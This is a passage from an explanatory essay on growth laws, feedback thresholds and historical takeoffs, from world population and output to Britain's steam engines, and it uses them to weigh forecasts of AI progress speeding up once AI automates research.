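# Whether research progress speeds up after a threshold: historical technological takeoffs and what they imply for AI

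## Growth laws and three kinds of threshold

Technological forecasters often plot a technology's past performance, fit a line or curve to the points, and extend it. This works fairly well over short spans. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But the line sometimes bends, and a forecast of the world economy extrapolated from the centuries before 1800 would have missed most of the growth that followed.

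In some forecasts, AI progress speeds up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. This raises the question of when past trends mislead forecasters about later progress. Here, "curveball effect" means that a trend bends upward after a threshold and so misleads people who extrapolated it. The term is informal and has no established source in the forecasting literature.

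### The growth law

Let A be the technology level, a number standing for how good a technology or a body of knowledge is. (Researchers measure it in many ways, from output per worker to the amount of computing a program needs for a given result.) The simplest law with room for feedback makes the yearly gain in A depend on A itself:

dA/dt = c·A^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant c scales that rate, and the exponent p sets how strongly it depends on the current level of A. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(p−1), from which the main cases follow.

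When p = 0, A gains the same amount every year whatever its level. This is linear growth, and the percentage rate falls as A gets bigger. When p = 1, the percentage rate is c at every level, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Values between 0 and 1 give growth between linear and exponential. With p = ½, for instance, A grows with the square of time. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic.

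If p = 2, each doubling time is inversely proportional to the level of A at which the doubling starts. Suppose A starts at 1 and first doubles in 10 years. The next doubling then takes 5 years, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The infinite series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … sums to 20, so A reaches infinity in the formula after 20 years.

| Year | Level of A | Growth rate at that moment | Level if A had kept doubling every 10 years |
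|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% a year | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% a year | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 20% a year | 2.8 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 40% a year | 3.4 |
| 18.75 | 16 | 80% a year | 3.7 |

A forecaster in year 10 who had seen one doubling in a decade would expect the next by year 20. It arrives in year 15, and when the forecaster expects a level just short of 4, the true level is 16. The forecaster's only mistake was assuming that p was 1. The equation and its constants stayed the same throughout, so no invention or event in year 10 caused the error.

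The doubling time halves exactly only when p = 2. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 1.1, if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next two take 9.3 and 8.7, and the formula reaches infinity after about 149 years. With noisy data covering only a few doublings, this growth would be hard to distinguish from an exponential, even though the two lead to very different futures.

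### Why nothing real reaches infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects the predicted infinity to occur. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the date at which the formula goes to infinity as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before then.

One such force is a ceiling. Physics limits how fast an aircraft can fly or how densely engineers can pack a chip, and A levels off as it approaches the limit. Another is the time that a feedback loop takes, which Ord illustrates with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI programs do all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and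 computer speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But designing, building and installing each generation of machines takes some minimum time, so only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains per round. If every round multiplies A by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential, perhaps a very steep one.

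Ord's argument also affects how one should interpret data. Suppose a measure A grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite at every date, so the growth isn't hyperbolic, though many would call it that. A rising growth rate is therefore evidence of acceleration, but only very weak evidence that A would become infinite at a finite date.

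None of this helps the forecaster in year 10, whose forecast went wrong long before any limit mattered. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time can still cover a large range of levels, and as Ord points out, such a model would have been useful.

### S-curves from the inside

Growth that meets a ceiling usually traces an S-curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation methods, describes the pattern as slow development, then a rapid rise that is steepest at an inflection point, then a slowdown. The standard version is the logistic curve. It takes exponential growth and adds a brake that tightens as A approaches a ceiling K:

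dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate is k·(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. The rate is 1% below k when A is at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below k at 10%, and 50% below k at the inflection point, where A is half of K. The percentage rate therefore falls from the start, while the absolute gain per year rises until the inflection point. If "acceleration" means a rise in the percentage growth rate, a logistic curve never accelerates, even though its first half bends upward.

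The early stages of a logistic curve are indistinguishable from an exponential, according to the entry on *technological forecasting* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, so people living through them can't tell where growth will level off. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable about aviation around 1965, when decades of steady gains had led some people to expect that aircraft would keep getting faster and that commercial space travel would soon arrive.

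The opposite mistake, predicting a levelling-off too soon, is at least as easy to make, and knowing that a ceiling exists helps very little in working out where it is. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander ("sigmoid" means S-shaped), collects examples of this mistake. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters expected solar installation to flatten year after year while it went on growing. Alexander picked his cases to make a point, so they don't show how often forecasters err in this direction. The evidence on energy is more systematic in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis. It finds biases in the standard ways of estimating S-curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies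 that matter most for cutting emissions.

Often a new technology takes over when an old one flattens, and the record becomes a series of S-curves. Astral Codex Ten interprets the airspeed record this way, as three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its own limits. Near the top of one curve, progress seems finished. When the next curve begins, the trend bends upward, and forecasts that extrapolated the plateau turn out too low. Over a long enough period, the steps may blur into a smooth trend, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued that long exponential trends in technology are envelopes around many S-curves. An upward bend can therefore occur without self-feeding growth. It may only mean that a new technology has replaced the old one, in which case the new curve has a ceiling too.

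### Where the exponent comes from

So far p is just a number. The usual explanation for it comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 tied the production of new ideas to the people looking for them:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Economists call this an idea production function. L is research labour and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace. The exponent φ gathers up everything that existing technology does to the search for more of it. Better instruments and a larger stock of knowledge push φ up. The exhaustion of easy finds pushes it down: nobody can discover the same idea twice, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes, and AI researchers have already used up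 some of their easiest gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. (Tadepalli and Ord write this exponent as 1 − β, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so φ = 1 − β.)

If the number of researchers is fixed, this is the growth law again with p = φ. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. The research workforce, L, has to grow to sustain that rate, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of L. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, a workforce growing 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year.

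That ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/(1−φ)

It gives the number of doublings of technology gained per doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now let the workforce depend on the technology. Better farming can feed more people, some of whom invent things. An AI program that needs half as much computing lets the same machines run twice as many copies of it. Ord writes the AI case as L = C·A, where C is the stock of computing hardware and A the efficiency of the programs. Putting this into the idea production function gives

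dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

so with hardware fixed, p = λ + φ. Growth accelerates when λ + φ is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than 1 − φ. If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by 1 − φ turns this into r > 1. The two conditions are the same. (If φ is above 1, growth accelerates even with a fixed workforce, and the ratio r stops being a useful guide.)

Tadepalli explains that when r is above 1, doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of the automated workforce, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires. A small change in φ can move r across this threshold. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, p is 0.9 and r is about 0.83, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If φ rises to 0.6, p becomes 1.1 and r becomes 1.25, and each doubling is about 7% shorter. *What if automating AI R&D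 triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r for AI between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty.

The letter r has several meanings in this literature. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research, while Ord uses it for the exponent of the growth law, called p above. Tadepalli's version for efficiency adds a factor for how strongly a higher technology level raises the research that each unit of computing can do. In the example with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.6, Ord's r is 1.1 and Chan and colleagues' r is 1.25 for the same process. In every version, 1 is the dividing line between acceleration and fading, so a reader who mixes them up can still tell which is happening, but any calculation of speed will be wrong.

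Other terms are also used inconsistently. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines "superexponential" growth as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the change in yearly gains is increasing, but every ordinary exponential also meets this definition. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress are compressed into months or less, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord's minimum loop time would rule out an explosion under the stricter definition, but it would still allow progress many times faster than today's.

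The exponents can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues use the local value of p, the percentage rise in the pace of new ideas when A rises by 1%. They stress that p can be above 1 for a while and then drop as researchers run short of data, computing or human judgement. Such a spurt of acceleration could still be very consequential.

### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold is a level beyond which the same small improvement has a much larger effect than before. At least three mechanisms produce thresholds, and forecasters get much more warning from some than from others.

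A feedback loop has a threshold where its multiplier passes one. The usual example is a nuclear chain reaction, which *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies to AI. Adding a little uranium raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above, and a reaction that would have died out keeps growing. The physics is the same on both sides of the threshold, but over a thousand rounds a multiplier of 0.99 shrinks any starting quantity to almost nothing, while 1.01 enlarges it about 21,000 times. A constant multiplier above one, with rounds of constant length, gives only exponential growth. The condition r > 1 is more demanding because it requires each doubling of research effort to produce more than one doubling of researchers. In either case, somebody who can measure the multiplier can see it approaching one, even though the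 output may change very little until late.

Smooth improvement can also carry a technology across the threshold at which it becomes useful. An aircraft engine might gain a few per cent in power per kilogram every year, but the aircraft stays on the ground until the engine is powerful enough to lift it. People can then do something new, without any feedback or change in the engine's rate of improvement. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this problem for extrapolation, since a forecaster may correctly predict a technology's performance and still not know what level of performance matters.

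Scoring methods can create the same appearance. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, raising reliability per step from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. On a pass-or-fail test, the ability seems to appear suddenly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) cites work on one model in which an apparently abrupt new ability was largely an artefact of this kind, and became smooth on a continuous measure. This is a good reason to distrust jumps on pass-or-fail tests as evidence about what is happening inside a system. But customers still experience the jump if only finished tasks are worth anything to them.

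The remaining mechanism is a last missing component that makes the others work. *If Anyone Builds It* raises the possibility that an AI system with strong reasoning and poor long-term memory might improve abruptly once somebody fixed the memory. Suppose a machine's performance is the product of five components, each scored from 0 to 1. Four are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.05, so the whole scores about 0.03. Raising the fifth to 0.9 brings the whole to 0.59, an eighteenfold gain. The earlier work on the other four was real progress, but it barely showed in the overall score because the fifth was so low.

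This is the hardest of the three to forecast, because the overall performance curve doesn't show how close the last component is. It is also the easiest to invoke without evidence. Almost any disappointing technology could be one component short of success, and supporting that claim requires showing that the other parts are already good enough, which usually means knowing what the finished thing needs. Nobody knows this for intelligence, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges. Its main evidence is that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have broadly the same parts, yet only humans went to the moon. That does look like a threshold, but it is a single case, and the comparison can't show whether the threshold was a loop (language making more language worthwhile), a level of usefulness or a final component.

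### Jumps, acceleration and takeoff

A jump, which some writers call a "discontinuity", is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For a technology that improves 5% a year, a one-off gain of 63% is a ten-year jump. If improvement then returns to 5% a year, the technology stays ten years ahead of its old trend, but growth hasn't accelerated.

Acceleration is a rise in the percentage growth rate, and it doesn't require a jump. In the example with p = 2, the level rises smoothly. A takeoff is a lasting change from slow to fast progress, whether or not it began with a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum essay about the approach to human-level AI, aims to distinguish discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, because people often confuse the two. An argument that AI will advance without sudden jumps is not by itself a reason to think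 it will advance slowly.

The three kinds of threshold don't correspond one-to-one with these growth patterns. Supplying a missing component tends to produce a jump, and whether a takeoff follows depends on whether the repaired machine then helps to improve itself. A feedback loop whose multiplier passes one can take off without a jump. When a technology becomes useful, its sales may take off while its technical performance keeps improving at the same slow pace, so whether there seems to have been a takeoff can depend on which of the two is measured.

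The choice of scale can have the same result even for a single achievement. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, if strength is defined by the odds of winning. By that definition, the programs have improved exponentially.

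## World population and output since prehistory

Human population growth has sped up over a longer period than any other growth on record. Around 10,000 BC the population was growing at a rate that would double it in about 15,000 years. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year, fast enough to double in about 34 years. Several researchers have asked whether one law of hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, fits the whole period.

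### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and used the data to estimate how steeply. They reasoned that people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so an extra person may make survival easier for everybody else. In the usual biological model, by contrast, animals compete for the same food, so crowding slows growth and the population follows an S-curve.

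They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out any that seemed to be copies of others, and got

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Because the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left doubles the population. This is the growth law with p at about 2. By the engineers' calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extrapolated backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

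Thirty years after publication, the forecast was still slightly low. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, and *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives 3.0 and 5.3 billion. But growth had already slowed from a peak of 2.02% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s, while the formula required 2.7% by 1990 and more each year after that. For 1998 the formula gives 6.4 billion, and DeLong (1998) puts the actual figure at about 6 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion, some two hundred times the actual population of a little over 8 billion.

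A forecaster could have seen the break by about 1980 by watching the growth rate, but comparing only population totals with the curve would have given no warning for three decades.

### How more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that population growth speeds up as population rises, but they had no economic model to explain why. The economist Michael Kremer built one from two old ideas.

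A technology doesn't wear out when more people use it. Inventing a plough takes the same work whether ten people or ten million use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. So Kremer sets the percentage growth rate of technology equal to g·N, where N is population and g is research productivity per person.

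The other idea, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology ends up supporting more people at the old standard of living. With a fixed amount of land, total output is A·N^α, where A is productivity, N is population and α is below 1. Income per person therefore falls as the population grows. The population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income eventually returns to that level after technology improves. If land's share of output is one-third, α is two-thirds, and doubling A eventually allows eight times as many people.

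Putting the two together gives

dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]·N²

so the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, and p is 2. More people produce more ideas, the ideas raise the number who can eat, and the larger population produces ideas faster still.

Growth can still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage (φ = 0 in the idea production function). The population growth rate then rises with N^(2/3) instead of N, so growth still accelerates. More generally, if L in the idea production function grows in proportion to the population that technology can support, growth accelerates whenever r is above 1−α, or about one-third. The threshold is this low because each doubling of technology supports eight times as many potential inventors.

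Another objection is that populous countries have often been poor and not very inventive. Kremer replies that technology spreads between countries. Belgium is rich because it can use what the rest of the world has invented, regardless of its own population. The model therefore applies to the whole world, or to regions with no contact with each other.

His data run from one million BC to 1990. A selection:

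| Year | People (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people is associated with population growth that is about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin. The largest exceptions have well-known causes, such as the Mongol conquests, the Black Death, and the Thirty Years' War coinciding with the fall of the Ming dynasty.

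### Regions cut off by rising seas

A correlation between two rising quantities is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer looked for something closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and his model predicts that they would have advanced faster.

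When Columbus reconnected the hemispheres, the ranking of regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. Tasmania, which is slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions still inhabited would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

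Those odds assume the regions differed only in size. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, and the test can't separate that advantage from having more inventors. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if growth responds to population more than six times as strongly as in Kremer's main regression. Even then, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while his own figure is 0.36. He attributes part of the gap to poor data and differences in land, and concedes that flaws in the model may explain some of it. The island evidence supports a link between population size and invention, but does little to establish the exact shape of the curve.

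### One smooth curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the smooth curve and improved the statistics. He mostly worked with gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and estimated how the growth rate depends on the level:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B is p − 1, where p comes from the growth law. Growth therefore accelerates if B is positive.

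Earlier studies added a separate random error to each observation, even though a plague in one century lowers the population and so slows growth in the next. Roodman's model instead applies small random shocks continuously and carries their effects forward, as models of share prices do. It treats the historical record as one of many possible paths, and in some of the others an epidemic delays the wheel by a thousand years. With data from 10,000 BC onwards, the estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without further shocks, each doubling would then take about 32% less time than the one before. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from the preceding data.

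When the model is extrapolated from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. The chance that no explosion ever comes is about one in 10^69, assuming the equation is right and stays right. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, since it would break the laws of physics. He suggests reading the result as a sign of where the economy may be heading. Output may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the system may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. In either case, the world economy would be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

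Recent growth is well below the rate this curve implies. If one ignores shocks and depreciation, a hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

### A sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson looked at much the same history and saw a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each far faster than the last. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits world output first with a sum of four exponentials and then, in the version he prefers, with three exponentials and transitions that can be sharp or gradual.

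| Era | Doubling time, four added exponentials | Doubling time, three blended exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In this account, growth rates stay constant within an era. The old economy contains a faster-growing sector that is too small to affect total growth until it becomes most of the economy. Hanson tentatively points to science as an example. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output at that time took about a century to double. A faster way of growing may also be impossible until the economy is large or dense enough.

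He then asked what would happen if the next transition resembled earlier ones. In the preferred version of his model, the new doubling time is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and in the simpler version it is between about 18 days and four years. The date of the transition is much less certain. Some ways of counting put it in the past, and others around 2070 or in the next century. In one illustration, a new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. The effect a year earlier is under 0.4%, so the usual output statistics would have given almost no warning. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

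The basis for this is thin because it extrapolates from two or three past transitions, one of them the evolution of animal brains. In the preferred model, industry's doubling time approaches 6.3 years, but the actual doubling after 2000 took about 19 years.

Hanson's four exponential eras fit the past better than a hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the four exponentials have eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola has three, so a closer fit was to be expected. His test using only data up to 1900 is better evidence. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he prefers did worse, predicting 22-fold growth.

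AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that someone who believes growth comes in eras should expect slower growth for now than a continuous hyperbola implies, but possibly a much faster era at some point. Future growth on a hyperbola can be predicted from past growth, but if growth comes in eras, most of the information about what comes next is in some small sector that doesn't show up in the totals.

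### What the early figures can settle

Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the early data are too weak to tell these two readings apart. He wrote it for the Effective Altruism Forum, where the hyperbolic reading had become part of the case for expecting explosive growth from AI.

The sources support him on the quality of the data. Kremer's figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and the three before 10,000 BC come from a single 1960 article. Hanson calls those three "speculations" and replaced them with estimates based largely on genetics. The long series also do not confirm one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for a book on the long-term future, traces Angus Maddison's figures before 1500 largely to the same 1978 population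 atlas that Kremer used. DeLong's output series, the basis of Hanson's fit, takes its population from Kremer and calculates early income per person from population growth, so for most of history "world output" is derived from population estimates.

Kremer fairly replies that although an estimate for 100,000 BC may be off by a factor of several, growth was so close to zero that the error in the growth rate is tiny in absolute terms. The estimates are therefore good enough to show that growth has risen enormously since prehistory, but a smooth curve and a sequence of eras both predict that rise. Distinguishing between them requires knowing whether growth rose within the farming era, and the record for that period is ambiguous. By Kremer's figures, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Growth accelerated somewhat, but the earlier period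 includes the slow start of farming. Hanson's constant rate of about 0.08% for the farming era fits the later period well enough.

The strict hyperbola fits the period from AD 1 to 1100 poorly. If the population had grown without interruption from 170 million in AD 1, following the slope of Kremer's main regression, it would have reached infinity around 1120. The actual population in 1100 was about 320 million. Plagues and invasions can explain some of the shortfall, but these centuries don't strongly support a model that has to rely so heavily on such shocks to explain the gap.

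In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested, and rejected, the claim that B equals 1. Roodman thinks the important question is whether B is above 0, because any positive value gives accelerating growth that reaches infinity if extrapolated. He is right about the mathematics, and his own estimate of 0.55 is well above 0 and well below 1. But fitting a single curve to a series of ever-faster exponentials would also give a positive B, so the estimate can't distinguish such a series from continuous acceleration. The blog Cold Takes had relied on the accelerating pattern, but its reply, *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit and the pattern far from certain.

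Some recent evidence also supports steps of another kind. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the amounts grew larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the additive pattern across countries and periods. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) These findings make a single smooth law for the last four centuries harder to believe, though they don't directly contradict a hyperbola in population, because they concern productivity and not total output.

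### The demographic transition

Whatever the shape of the earlier curve, population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s because richer people had fewer children, not because food or space ran out. This demographic transition broke the feedback loop between population and output, since extra output no longer led to extra people.

Kremer's fuller model shows how the loop could bring this about by itself. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, so nobody gets richer. In reality, people can only have children so fast. While technology improved slowly, births kept up and income per person stayed near its old level. As the population grew and ideas came faster, births began to lag and income per person rose. Higher income at first raised population growth because fewer people died, but past a certain level it reduced births more than deaths, and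 population growth fell.

Economists offer several reasons for the fall in births. As wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's view that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth fell to about 1% a year, as Kremer's model had implied it eventually would.

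Technology kept improving. Kremer expects its growth rate to continue rising for some time after population growth peaks, because the number of potential inventors is still increasing. But if φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero once the research workforce stops growing.

### Why machine labour might restore the loop

After the transition, more people still meant more ideas, and more ideas still meant more output, but more output no longer led to more people. Factories can turn extra output into extra machines regardless of how many children people have. If machines could do the work of people, including research, the number of workers would again rise with output. A comment on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, an essay about the end of hyperbolic population growth, argues that because AI programs can copy themselves, the size of the human population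 would no longer be the main constraint.

Growth theory gives this some support. Roodman shows that when output feeds back into every input of a standard growth model, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either dwindles or explodes. In one pair of simulations, a difference of about 0.3% in starting values separates permanent poverty from an explosion around 1800, a date he chose the values to produce. Steady growth appears when the modeller sets the growth of some input from outside the model, and human population has been the natural choice. Machine labour could remove that fixed input. Hanson mentions formal models in which it cuts the economy's doubling time to a year or less. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite research on growth models when they call a runaway feedback loop from automated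 research plausible.

Population growth accelerated for thousands of years, but this required r above only about one-third. Ord's AI programs on fixed hardware need r above 1 to accelerate, because doubling their efficiency doubles the research labour instead of multiplying it by eight, as in the population case. The historical acceleration is therefore compatible with a value of r too low for AI software to take off by itself. The requirement becomes easier to meet if the extra output also pays for more hardware.

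## The Industrial Revolution

Britain's industrialisation is the standard case of an economic takeoff. Economists took the word from the American economic historian W. W. Rostow, who used it in a 1955 paper, *The take-off into self-sustained growth*. His book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) sorted all societies into five stages, from the traditional society to the age of high mass-consumption, with the take-off in the middle. According to the reference entry *take-off point*, this stage lasts perhaps 20 to 30 years, and growth is more or less assured afterwards. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

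British growth did last. It is much less clear that it began, or even sped up sharply, within two or three decades.

### Coal, iron and steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine, from the early 1710s, pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The next stroke then had to reheat the cold cylinder, which wasted most of the fuel. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (one horsepower sustained for an hour). At that rate they were worth running only at coal mines, on coal too broken up to sell. In Cornwall, where coal came by ship and then by mule, a large engine could use 12 tons a day, or 80 mule loads. Cornish Mining WHS's *Engineers and inventors* describes mines there that soon gave up their engines and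 went back to water wheels.

Near coal, though, the engine was part of a feedback loop, which Technics History's *The Triumvirate* (2021) traces. Engines drained and ventilated mines and lifted out the ore. Ironmakers used the coal to smelt iron, with more engines working the bellows, and some of the iron went into new engines. Coal, iron and engines each made the others cheaper, and engines that used less coal were worth running further from the mines.

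*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the fuel figures for later engines in the last two rows below. The other rows come from *Merchants and Mechanics*.

| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 45 |
| Newcomen, after small improvements by operators | 30 |
| Smeaton, 1772 | 17.6 |
| Watt, 1776 | 8.8 |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 |
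| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 |

(Crafts prints his figures as pounds per horsepower per year, but they only make sense per hour.)

The engineer John Smeaton kept Newcomen's design and tuned every part of it. Grace's Guide records that one of his engines did twice as much work per bushel of coal as the engine it replaced. James Watt changed the design by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Crafts estimates that the Watt engine used 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. But *The Cornish Pumping Engine* reports that 17 Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793 raised an average of 19.6 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel of coal. If a bushel weighed 84 to 94 pounds, they used 8.5 to 9.5 pounds per horsepower-hour, so Crafts's estimate looks too high for pumping engines.

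Watt patented the condenser in 1769 but for years couldn't get a good enough cylinder. Newcomen's engines had worked with badly shaped cylinders because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gap. Watt couldn't use water because it would have cooled the cylinder, which he was trying to keep hot. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and he soon built another for cylinders. It supported the boring bar at both ends, so the cutter ran straight instead of following the flaws in the casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. Accurate boring was a last missing component, and once Wilkinson supplied it, a design several years old became a commercial product. One of the first Watt engines went to Wilkinson's ironworks, where it blew air into a furnace.

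According to the table, fuel use fell by only about 0.7% a year from Newcomen's first engines to the late 1760s. Watt's improvement over Smeaton was a jump, since it would have taken about a century at that rate. Progress then slowed again, to about 0.8% a year until the mid-nineteenth century. Over roughly 190 years, efficiency rose more than twentyfold, doubling about every 42 years on average, but the doubling times did not get steadily shorter.

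A likely reason is that the loop didn't include invention. Engines made coal, iron and motion cheaper, but people still had to invent the improvements. In the idea production function, A rose without directly raising L, the amount of research labour. AI systems that did research would raise L directly, so steam power is a weak guide to how fast that loop might run.

### Machine tools

Engines also began to drive machine tools, the lathes, planers and boring machines that cut metal to shape. Machine tools can make the parts of better machine tools, which creates another feedback loop. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how this loop worked in a 1963 study of American toolmakers between 1840 and 1910.

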